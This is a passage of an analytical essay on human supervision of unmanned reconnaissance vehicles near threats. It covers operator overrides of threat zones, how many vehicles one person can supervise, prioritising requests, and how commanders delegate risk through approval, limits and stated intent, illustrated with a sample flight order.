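If the operator has just watched the launcher drive away, the best remedy is to correct the map. An override would let this aircraft through but leave the outdated zone in place for the next one, and it might switch off protection against launchers that are still there. The software should let the operator move or delete a zone and record the evidence for doing so. It should also always let the operator steer away from danger, because the Georgia Tech aircraft sometimes needed the operator to do so.

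It is harder to decide whether an operator should be allowed to fly into a threat zone that is correctly mapped. The main argument for allowing it is that the barrier keeping the vehicle out does not account for the value of the image. Avoiding the zone has the same priority whether the operator is idly curious or trying to find out if a convoy is about to be attacked. Agbeyibor and colleagues accept that speed may sometimes matter more than the vehicle's safety when nobody is aboard, and the same reasoning could apply to a valuable view.

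The argument against letting operators override the software is that they may have to decide when they are least prepared. An operator who has let software avoid threats for an hour may not know which other ships or radars are nearby, and the Georgia Tech results give some reason to worry about this. The risks of repeated overrides also add up, as the risks of repeated sorties do.

I would not settle this with a simple yes or no, because designers can permit an override in more than one way:

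| | Hard barrier | Timed override | Second person's approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View inside the zone | Never available | Available for a few minutes | Available if the approval comes in time |
| Link fails | Barrier stays on | Barrier returns when the time runs out | Barrier stays on unless someone has already approved |
| Who accepts the risk | Whoever set the barrier | Operator | Operator and approver |

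**A hard barrier** is the easiest option to understand and the hardest to misuse under pressure. It suits a vehicle that the owner can't replace, or one whose sensors an adversary must not capture. But it also limits what the mission can find out. If a commander orders this aircraft to stay 40 kilometres away, its camera won't be able to recognise the launchers, and the staff should know that before they send it.

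**A timed override** lets the operator fly the vehicle inside the zone for a limited time. Flying from the edge to 25 kilometres and back takes about five minutes, plus the time needed to turn. If the chance of loss is 2% for each minute inside, it is about 10% for one visit and about 26% for three. The software should therefore limit renewals as well as the length of each visit.

Switching the barrier back on when the time runs out could also fail. At 25 kilometres, h is 625 − 1,600 = −975. With k at 0.5, the formula would require the aircraft to move away at almost 10 kilometres a minute, but it can fly at only 6. The software would find no permitted command, the same fault that sent the simulated aircraft into danger at Georgia Tech. A timed override needs a prepared escape manoeuvre, like the backup turn on the F-16, and the timer should show when the aircraft has to start leaving.

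A second person's approval helps most when that person knows something the operator doesn't, such as the state of the rest of the fleet or a recent report about the launcher. Someone looking at the same map will probably make the same mistake. Approval also takes time. During a two-minute wait, the aircraft flies 12 kilometres, perhaps circling where a radar can detect it, and the launcher may leave.

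A second person will also refuse some good requests. Suppose operators make 100 requests and 10 are mistaken. An approver who catches 6 of the mistakes but refuses 10% of the good requests prevents 6 bad flights and loses 9 useful ones. That is worthwhile if losing an aircraft matters much more than missing a picture, but less so if the vehicle is cheap.

Neither the F-16 tests nor the Georgia Tech experiment compared these rules. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a sea trial in which five participants took remote control of a real unmanned vessel, but it was a small research vessel with no adversary nearby. A useful experiment would give operators a reason to enter a zone, put some zones in the wrong place, and count the views gained as well as the vehicles lost.

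Until someone tests it, a timed override with a built-in exit seems the best default for an expendable unmanned aircraft. The commander could limit the number and length of overrides before take-off, and the operator would need a second person's approval only to exceed those limits. For a scarce or secret vehicle, I'd keep the hard barrier and require approval for any exception, preferably before the aircraft is close enough for the delay to matter.

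## How many vehicles one person can supervise near threats

An operator supervising one aircraft can usually respond as soon as it reaches the edge of an engagement zone, but an operator supervising six may be busy with another aircraft, so the one at the edge has to wait, possibly within range of a launcher. Armed forces still want each operator to supervise more vehicles because operators are scarce and take time and money to train.

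### The fan-out formula

Researchers estimate the possible number from three times:

- *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably without attention.
- *Interaction time* is how long the operator must spend on a vehicle to get it working acceptably again.
- *Waiting time* is how long a vehicle works poorly, or not at all, before the operator gets to it.

*Fan-out* is the largest number of vehicles that one operator can control effectively. Without waiting, the formula is:

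fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can work alone for 6 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, fan-out is 7. While one aircraft works alone, the operator can give a minute to each of the other six. With waiting, the formula becomes:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft also waits 2 minutes for attention, fan-out drops to 3.

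This version counts each minute an aircraft waits as a minute of the operator's time. That makes sense when the aircraft is waiting because the operator hasn't noticed the problem or is still working out what is wrong. It is too cautious when the operator is busy with another aircraft, because it counts the same minute twice.

The figure of 7 also assumes that no two aircraft need attention at once. If both times vary at random around the same averages of 6 minutes and 1 minute, as in a standard queueing model, the average wait with seven aircraft is about 1.6 minutes, and at least one aircraft is waiting 60% of the time. With three aircraft, the average wait is about 19 seconds.

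Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, argue that neglect and interaction times alone can't predict much of what vehicles do. They had 64 people direct two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles that fetched objects from a building. After eight minutes, the building blew up, destroying any vehicles still inside.

Larger teams collected more objects, though eight vehicles did not collect significantly more than six. Larger teams also lost more vehicles. A short delay in collecting an object did little harm, but getting a vehicle out required the right decision at the right moment. Several vehicles could need help in the last minute, which an average over the whole mission would not show. Someone who counted only the objects would have chosen a larger team and overlooked the additional vehicle losses.

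### What waiting costs near a threat

Suppose an aircraft in a threatened area has a 2% chance of being shot down each minute, and it needs the operator's approval to leave. The risk of losing it is about 1% if the operator takes 30 seconds to respond and about 10% if the operator takes 5 minutes. Over a quiet stretch of sea, the same delays might only waste fuel.

Threats also shorten neglect time. An aircraft that can safely go unwatched for 6 minutes over open water may need a check every 2 minutes near the headland, because a launcher could move or a radar could switch on. If each interaction takes 1 minute, the shorter neglect time reduces fan-out from 7 to 3. If each interaction takes 2 minutes, fan-out falls to 2, not counting the time aircraft spend waiting for the operator.

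The number of vehicles one person can supervise in safe conditions doesn't carry over to areas near threats, where each vehicle can be left unattended for less time. Automatic avoidance can restore some of this neglect time, but only while the software's map of the threats is accurate.

### What experienced operators managed

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) gives the most detailed counts of how many vehicles one experienced military operator can supervise, based on four studies in a simulated control room in Israel. Its best-known figure, 15 aircraft for one person, applies only to monitoring the aircraft's health and status.

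The five operators in that study first compared each aircraft's readings with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. With five aircraft, they needed 5 minutes to check each one and found the work exhausting within an hour. The researchers then put all the readings on one screen and marked the abnormal ones. This cut the check to 2 minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about 5 seconds.

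With simpler displays, operators could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft. In one version, they felt they were losing control when the 17th was added. When the researchers added graphs that helped operators find the cause of a fault, the number fell to 10 because the operators spent more time on diagnosis.

In the second study, ten operators also had to use the cameras. When they tracked a vehicle through a city, they kept the camera locked on it 31% of the time with one aircraft and 42% with two linked aircraft. With three aircraft, they had to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

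One person did much better with three aircraft in the third study, where all of them watched the same building and software could repeat a camera pattern or make one aircraft follow another. A team of three, without these tools, missed fewer vehicles but took longer to settle into the task:

| Three aircraft watching one building | One operator with tools | Team of three without tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
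| Missed vehicles leaving | 3% | 1% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 8% | 25% |
| Time to settle into the mission | 3.5 minutes | 13 minutes |

Some operators working alone with four aircraft ignored one of the video feeds. Porat and colleagues conclude that one person can manage the mission and cameras of at most three aircraft. The second study suggests that even three is too many when the aircraft are doing unrelated jobs.

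The fourth study used ground vehicles that patrolled a fence at 7 kilometres per hour. When one person both drove a vehicle and watched the fence, they took 9 seconds to identify a hazard, compared with 3 seconds when two people shared the work. Someone who only watched the cameras of five vehicles took 4.5 seconds, so people were slower when they combined two tasks on one vehicle than when they only monitored five.

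These groups were small, with only three people in parts of the last study. In the health-monitoring study, the same five operators tried each new display at least a month after the last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had designed the tools themselves and had not yet tested them in the field, and nobody fired on the aircraft in the simulations.

Counts of how many vehicles one person can supervise are now mainly of historical interest, because they date from when people had to interpret most of the video themselves. In earlier work reviewed by Porat and colleagues, the number was 4 to 5 vehicles under management by consent and 8 to 12 under management by exception. Software can now do more of the interpretation, which may raise the limit of three, but somebody still has to deal with its mistakes and with several aircraft needing help at once.

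### When software shares the work

Software that identifies targets can reduce the operator's workload, but it can also make the software's mistakes easier to miss. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested this with 41 people, more than half of whom had never used a drone. Each supervised four simulated aircraft that flew themselves along possible convoy routes and photographed soldiers. The participants had to classify the soldiers as friendly, neutral or enemy, then choose the route without enemies.

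Each person flew four five-minute missions. In the *manual* mission, the software found soldiers but didn't classify them. With *advice*, it suggested a classification, and with *consent* it filled one in for the person to confirm. With *veto*, it classified and filed each picture by itself, and the person could correct it afterwards. (That gives the operator less control than management by exception, where they can object before the software acts.)

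| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto clearly improved identification and lowered workload and stress. Advice did neither, apparently because people still had to study every picture and enter the answer. People left the software's labelling mistakes uncorrected most often with veto. The differences in route choice are too small to support much of a conclusion.

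Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the four arrangements. That result is hard to interpret because Rebensky and colleagues had removed six people whose trust ratings or manual photograph counts were far from average. These people may have been the most likely to rely on the software too much or too little.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory tested RoboLeader, a software agent through which an operator could direct a team of robots. In the earliest experiment, people found fewer targets and reported a higher workload with eight ground robots than with four. RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13% but didn't help people find more targets.

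In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) asked 28 people to surround a slow truck with four simulated ground robots while looking for armed insurgents in the robots' video. Participants succeeded 63% of the time when they planned the routes themselves and 89% of the time when RoboLeader helped plan them. Their average workload score fell from 63.9 to 58.4. But participants found just under two-thirds of the insurgents in every condition, so the help with routes didn't improve their search. The researchers also surveyed trust but didn't report the answers.

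*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a later experiment that came closer to working near threats. Thirty people supervised a convoy of a drone, an unmanned ground vehicle and the crewed vehicle they were supposedly riding in. They had to reroute the convoy around hazards and watch for armed people on all sides.

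| | No help | RoboLeader keeps the spacing | RoboLeader also proposes routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Workload score | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Situation-awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |

Most of the gain in detection came from automating the spacing, a tedious job that required people to keep stopping and starting vehicles. Also automating the route proposals reduced workload further but didn't help people detect more threats. Situation awareness didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements.

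Operators' spatial ability also mattered. Without RoboLeader, people who did well on a spatial orientation test answered 84% of the situation-awareness questions correctly, compared with 57% for those who did poorly. With it, the two groups scored nearly the same. A commander who assigns every operator the same number of vehicles may therefore overload some of them, especially if the software fails.

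### Why operators step in

Field trials can show what operators do when they are free to leave the robots alone. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 search-and-rescue missions adapted from the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robots looked for objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins that stood in for survivors.

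Four of the missions were hour-long runs in caves. The other 12 were half-hour runs at an outdoor test site, where two expert operators each worked with three or four ground robots. In half of the outdoor runs, the operator could intervene at any time. In the other half, the robots chose where to go, and the operator only confirmed what they found.

| Six outdoor missions of each kind | Operator could intervene | Robots chose where to go |
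| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects found (of 96) | 90 | 81 |
| Average time until the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to submitting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Operators intervened partly to send robots to areas they expected to be productive, and partly to get them through places where the robots tended to go wrong. In one mission without intervention, an added obstacle left a narrow gap, and the robots got stuck in an area they had already covered. In the matching mission, the operator got them past that point. On the less troublesome courses, the robots did about as well without intervention.

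Operators rarely drove the robots by hand, doing so for an average of about two minutes per mission. They mostly set priorities and let the robots work out how to follow them. A reconnaissance operator could likewise give the woods on the headland priority over the open coast, using knowledge that the search software may not have.

Operators also took longer to report findings when they steered the search. Robinson and colleagues had not asked operators to submit reports quickly, and each operator did the run with intervention first, so practice may have made the second run faster. The delay would still matter in reconnaissance, because a launcher could drive away while the operator was moving another vehicle to a better place to search.

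The two operators were specialists, each with at least two years and about 100 hours of experience with the system. They said they trusted the robots more after watching them work alone, though they didn't always understand what the robots were doing. A safety observer carrying an emergency stop button also followed each robot. The missions showed that one operator could direct three or four robots in a search, but not that one person could run the whole operation.

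### Giving orders in ordinary language

Software built on a language model could turn an operator's order, such as "Search the woods with all four aircraft and stay away from the harbour", into four routes. The most obvious benefit is a shorter interaction time. If giving an order takes 15 seconds and checking the resulting plan takes 30, then with 6 minutes of neglect time, fan-out rises from 7 to 9. But if the software gets one order in ten wrong and each mistake takes 3 minutes to fix, the average interaction time rises to 63 seconds and the gain disappears.

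A mistaken order can also send all four aircraft to the wrong place at once. The spacecraft planner OrbitTAMP, described earlier, leaves blank anything the operator hasn't specified. This precaution is useful here because an order to "stay away" could mean 5 kilometres or 40.

Operators who give orders in language still have to decide what to do. An operator who needs a minute to judge whether a picture is worth the risk will still need that minute, however quickly they can then give the order.

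A developer's claim that one person can control 50 drones is easier to judge when we know what that person did. Launching 50 drones with a one-sentence order shows that the software can distribute the order. To show that one person can supervise them near threats, a trial would also have to report how long the drones waited for help, how many were lost, what the operator missed and how many other people helped. The German Aerospace Center's display for a pilot with several drones, also described earlier, still needs that kind of evidence.

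### Which request should the operator answer first?

When several vehicles need attention, the order in which the operator responds can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose three requests reach the headland operator almost together:

- Aircraft A, in a safe area, needs a new place to search. This will take 3 minutes.
- Aircraft B, in a threatened area, needs approval to leave. This will take 1 minute, and B has a 2% chance of being shot down for each minute it waits.
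- Aircraft C, also in a safe area, has seen what may be a launcher driving away. Pointing the camera will take 1 minute. The chance of identifying the launcher is 80% now and falls by 10 percentage points a minute.

| Rule | Order | B's risk while waiting | C's chance of identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By arrival | A, B, C | 6% | 40% |
| By danger to the vehicle | B, A, C | 0% | 40% |
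| By expected intelligence | C, A, B | 8% | 80% |
| By cost of delay | C, B, A | 2% | 80% |

Answering requests in order of arrival is simple and ensures that every vehicle gets a turn, but it makes B and C wait behind A's request, which isn't urgent. Answering the vehicle in most danger first protects B, but it treats A and C as equal because both are safe, and C's launcher gets away while the operator finds A somewhere to search. Ranking requests by expected intelligence puts B last because an aircraft that is leaving will contribute no more intelligence.

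The last rule combines danger and intelligence by comparing the points lost for each minute a request is delayed. The earlier route example gave 10 points for an identification and deducted 20 for a lost aircraft. With those weights, delaying C loses 1 point a minute (10% of 10) and delaying B loses 0.4 (2% of 20), so C should go first. If the deduction for a lost aircraft were 60 points, delaying B would lose 1.2 points a minute and B should go first. When requests take different amounts of time, the software should also favour short ones, because they hold up the others less.

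I'd rank the vehicles by the expected loss from delay by default, but the estimates may be wrong. If a launcher is missing from the software's data, the software will put the aircraft near it at the bottom of the list. An aircraft with a broken sensor may not send an alert. The operator therefore needs to see all the vehicles, including those that haven't sent alerts, and to be able to change the order. A limit on how long any vehicle can go unchecked would also help.

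The list shouldn't keep changing while the operator is reading it. Each switch between vehicles takes time, and an operator interrupted while judging a picture may have to start again. Software could interrupt only when waiting would do more harm than interrupting, and hold back routine requests when the operator is overloaded.

Detecting overload is still difficult. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) measured the brain activity and eye movements of five students who supervised several simulated drones looking for wildfires. The combined measurements had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of how much the students had to do. That is promising for such a small group, but the index didn't measure whether anyone was about to miss something important.

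## Delegating risk: approval, intent and responsibility

An operator supervising six aircraft can't approve every risk each one takes, so some of those decisions have to be covered by orders written before take-off or left to the aircraft's software. Somebody still has to decide whether a picture of a headland, for example, is worth the risk of losing an aircraft or alerting the adversary to the surveillance.

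The operator is badly placed to decide how much risk to accept. They can see the target, but they may not know how many aircraft the fleet has left, whether diplomats are negotiating with the adversary, or whether an informant prompted the flight. The commander knows more of this, or can find out, and is responsible for the result. The harder problem is conveying the commander's judgement to a vehicle that may be out of contact when that judgement is needed.

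There are three ways to delegate risk. Suppose a fishing fleet has anchored under an unmanned aircraft's planned route, and the fishermen could report the aircraft by phone.

If a person approves each action, the aircraft reports the boats and waits until someone chooses a detour. If the commander has set limits in advance, the aircraft checks its route against a maximum chance of loss and of detection. It flies straight over the boats if nobody programmed the software to treat fishermen as a detection risk. If the commander has stated an intent, such as keeping the launcher crews unaware of the flight, the software has to infer that fishermen have phones and may know the crews. It may do this correctly, but it may also rate a four-hour detour as acceptable to avoid them.

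### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a weapon might roam a large area for a long time with no supervisor. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on earlier work by Ekelhof and Eklund to list four things that definitions usually require:

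1. Operators know the system and the situation well enough to make informed decisions.
2. They can change or stop what the system is doing, and have time to understand it first.
3. Designers have tested the system enough for it to behave predictably and reliably.
4. A framework of accountability covers the system from design to retirement.

For the headland, this would mean that the operator can see the aircraft turn towards the launchers and has time to stop it.

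Hepworth and colleagues in Australia want to replace this idea with "meaningful human command". Devitt introduced the term in 2023 and proposed "advance control directives", instructions for what an autonomous system may do in various scenarios, modelled on those patients leave about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves the method to subordinates. A person keeps authority over the mission's purpose while the machine works out how to carry it out.

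Hepworth and colleagues describe control as micro-management, which is a little unfair, since their definition doesn't require anyone to steer the machine remotely. An operator who set limits, watched the aircraft and could recall it would meet all four requirements. Their main objection is to the second requirement, that a person be able to step in while the machine is acting. They argue that this depends on a communications link that an adversary can attack, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive.

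The United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which both sides could probably accept.

### The vehicle that took a detour

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate command with a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, and surface-to-air threats rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander picks the middle one, which is partly covered by trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report if its exposure rises above normal. If a deviation will add more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

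The ground is dry, and the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey, and notifies the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The concealed way round would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a message explaining the detour, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle sends another saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead immediately. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway through the detour, notes that it has exceeded its risk threshold for the sake of the mission, and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

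The vehicle may have stayed within its orders, although Hepworth and colleagues suggest otherwise. The commander told it to notify them but did not tell it to wait for an answer, and it tried to notify them. If the commander meant "wait for my approval", the order should have included those words. A human driver might have guessed this from the commander's tone. The 7% may or may not include the time already lost to the dust. If it doesn't, the total delay is 9–10%.

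### Was the detour supervised?

Nobody supervised the decision to start the detour. The commander could still have ordered the vehicle back when the message arrived, so the approval had some effect, but it could not have prevented the first part of the detour or any ambush there.

Hepworth and colleagues' best answer is that supervision covers the whole mission. The army had trained, tested and certified the vehicle for this job. The commander chose the route, set the thresholds and heard the vehicle repeat the order back. Afterwards, people could examine its decisions as they would a human subordinate's. Hepworth and colleagues add that a machine's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions, so losing the communications link does not remove human responsibility.

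That answer deals well with responsibility, but how well it provides supervision depends on the testing beforehand and the review afterwards, and the review can easily go wrong. A commander who knows that the soldier survived will tend to approve, so a fair review judges the decision by the information the vehicle had when it reached the tree. A commander who approves every overrun has also raised the limit without deciding to. If reviews keep finding that 7% detours were sensible, the next order should allow 7%.

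In this case, going ahead was reasonable. On a one-hour journey, a 5% delay is 3 minutes and a 7% delay is 4.2 minutes, so the detour was only 72 seconds over the limit. Reversing to the last place where the vehicle's messages got through and asking again might easily have taken longer, with a wounded soldier on board.

A reconnaissance aircraft in a similar position can usually go home, losing an image rather than a patient. Breaking its limit could also lead to detection, which is irreversible, whereas arriving 72 seconds late does limited harm. The story therefore supports letting a vehicle exceed a small time limit to save a life much more than it supports letting one risk discovery for a sharper image.

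### The case for delegation

People who want vehicles to act on intent argue that links fail, that threats move faster than anyone can approve a response, and that armed forces already trust people to act on intent.

The claim about links is well supported. Some of the Reapers lost in the Iran war crashed after their operators lost contact, and an undersea vehicle is out of contact for most of its voyage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. policy group, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy in weapons, but points out that no person can stop a mistake during that time. An unarmed vehicle's mistakes are usually less deadly, which makes delegation easier to accept. But a failed link only shows that the vehicle needs instructions for that period, and it can follow an instruction such as "finish this pass, then go home" without interpreting anyone's intent.

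When an aircraft needs to escape a threat, waiting for approval takes too long. Moving closer is seldom as urgent, although it can be when a launcher is driving away. A commander can therefore let the aircraft retreat on its own but require approval before it approaches.

There isn't much evidence for letting software take a decision away from a person who is available to make it. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that may eventually take control from a pilot when time is short. In a preliminary study, participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a strike mission. Their average performance was 64% with no assistance, 81% with an ordinary autopilot, and 89% when the software recommended taking over. Participants could refuse those recommendations, so the result supports giving pilots good advice, but the study did not test taking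 control without their consent.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with people. Mission command is official doctrine in NATO and several of its members' armies, though practice varies a lot. It works between people because they have trained together and can lose each other's trust. In 2020, Bunker judged that mutual trust can't apply to machines, and that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply only partly. After working through their story, Hepworth and colleagues changed all four partial answers to "yes". But they wrote the story themselves and included a vehicle that understood its orders, so the story isn't evidence that a real vehicle would.

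Researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but nobody has defined or measured how well a machine understands a mission. Having the vehicle repeat its order catches some misunderstandings, but software can repeat an order perfectly and later misapply it.

### A political consequence outside the limits

Suppose the two governments announce talks in the afternoon, and the adversary's delegation crosses the bay by ferry that night. To avoid a radar, the aircraft circles above the ferry for twenty minutes. It stays within its limits on loss and detection, but a person might have seen at once how a foreign spy plane over the delegation would look.

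This is the most serious objection to delegating the decision, though it assumes that the operator is well informed. An operator near the end of a shift may not have heard about the talks, and if the talks are secret, almost nobody on the crew will know of them. The objection therefore shows that somebody who follows the politics needs to be able to reach the aircraft, not that an operator should approve every turn.

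That person also needs time to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is too short for anyone to work out what a flight means politically.

Commanders can reduce the problem by giving orders an expiry time, by putting some places off limits however well the vehicle could observe from them, and by sending a recall that the vehicle can receive without transmitting. An undersea vehicle may not receive the recall for weeks, so commanders should send it only where they could tolerate its discovery at any point in the voyage, even if the political situation changes.

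### What the official rules cover

U.S. officials have written far more about when a machine may fire than about when it may take risks to gather information. Their main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarizes the directive as a policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that requires testing and the ability for people to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways.

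The directive's best-known requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It guards against an "unintended engagement", which the 2012 version, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, defines as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators didn't mean to target. That definition doesn't cover losing a camera or exposing an informant.

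On those terms, the directive does not cover an unarmed aircraft taking photographs, and it covers only the weapons on an armed Reaper. It would not help the Reaper's operator decide whether a photograph justifies entering an engagement zone.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition of a weapon, in which the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If the aircraft's software labelled vehicles as launchers and sent their positions straight to a missile battery, weapons rules would then cover the labelling, but still not the decision to fly closer to make the label more certain.

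NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI would start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". It is unclear whether sending a camera into danger counts as one.

Broader rules on artificial intelligence do apply to reconnaissance. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's ethics principles require all its AI programmes to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required national security agencies to ensure that their AI is controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. A crew can do this with a Reaper while the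 link works, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it with an AI-guided undersea vehicle that does not communicate for weeks.

The memorandum also makes commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations in that passage concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't set out who answers for a lost aircraft or who may approve a sensitive flight. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, but no updated text appears to be public as of early October 2026. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so classified rules for sensitive reconnaissance may exist.

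The "risk envelope" in British orders comes closer, because it can cover escalation and discovery as well as loss. The commander must still decide how much of each risk to accept.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon order of 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals of equipment for stopping drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Passive sensors and other equipment that isn't a weapon will not need extensive legal review. The order doesn't cover reconnaissance aircraft, but the same approach would give an unarmed aircraft very little review even if its detection could start a crisis.

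The U.S. Army also plans to field autonomous reconnaissance systems faster, by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Commanders may therefore have to write their own limits before any rule on how to do so is published.

### A sample order

The invented order below for the headland flight uses all three methods. It states an intent for people to read, sets limits for the software to check, and requires approval for a few actions.

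| Part of the order | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Are there missile launchers on the headland? Answer by 03:00. |
| Purpose | At 04:00 the supply ships must choose whether to sail past the headland or around it. The launcher crews should not learn that anyone suspects them. |
| Loss limit | At most a 5% estimated chance of losing the aircraft, counted from take-off to landing. |
| Detection limit | At most a 20% estimated chance, counted the same way. |
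| Allowed without asking | Changing height, speed or route inside the search area. Leaving early at any time. |
| Needs the duty officer's approval | Entering a known engagement zone, crossing a border, circling near a passenger ship, or exceeding either limit. No reply means no. |
| If the link fails | Finish the current pass if it is within the limits, then go home. Start nothing that needs approval. |
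| Expiry | 03:00, or earlier on recall. After that, go home. |
| Record for review | For each change of plan: the time, what the aircraft had detected, its estimates of both risks, every message sent or missed, and who approved what. |

If the software recalculated the risk from the aircraft's current position instead of counting it from take-off, it could accept another 5% on each leg, and three such legs would carry a total risk of about 14%. The rule "no reply means no" removes the doubt that arose with the evacuation vehicle at the fallen tree. It applies only to actions that add risk, so the aircraft never has to wait for permission to leave.

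The record also helps to settle who answers for a loss. If the aircraft is lost while operating within its limits, the commander is responsible. A 5% limit means that about one in twenty flights at that level of risk will be lost, so a commander who accepted it shouldn't assume the operator was careless. If the duty officer approved an approach without authority under the order, the duty officer is responsible. If the software crossed a limit by itself, investigators should question the people who certified it, and the commander still has to explain the decision to rely on it.

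The order fails in the following case. At 02:30, the satellite link is down and the aircraft is about to return to base. The supply ships sailed early to beat a storm and are already close to the headland. The aircraft detects the launcher crews raising their missiles. It could warn the ships by emergency radio, but the broadcast would almost certainly reveal the aircraft.

Under the order, the aircraft must stay silent, because a broadcast would exceed the detection limit and nobody is available to approve it. The flight's purpose doesn't settle whether to broadcast, because the flight was meant both to protect the ships and to keep the crews from learning that anyone suspected them.

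Most commanders would probably want the aircraft to send the warning. A commander with an informant inside the launcher unit might hesitate, and the aircraft has no information about the informant. An extra line in its instructions could allow it to break radio silence when friendly ships are under threat, but an adversary who learned of that line could raise empty launchers to make hidden aircraft reveal their presence.

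A vehicle that could interpret intent might do the right thing here, which is a point in favour of Hepworth and colleagues. But the commander could not know beforehand which half of the purpose it would follow. To be certain, the commander has to decide before take-off whether the ships matter more than the secret, and someone on the staff has to think to raise the question.
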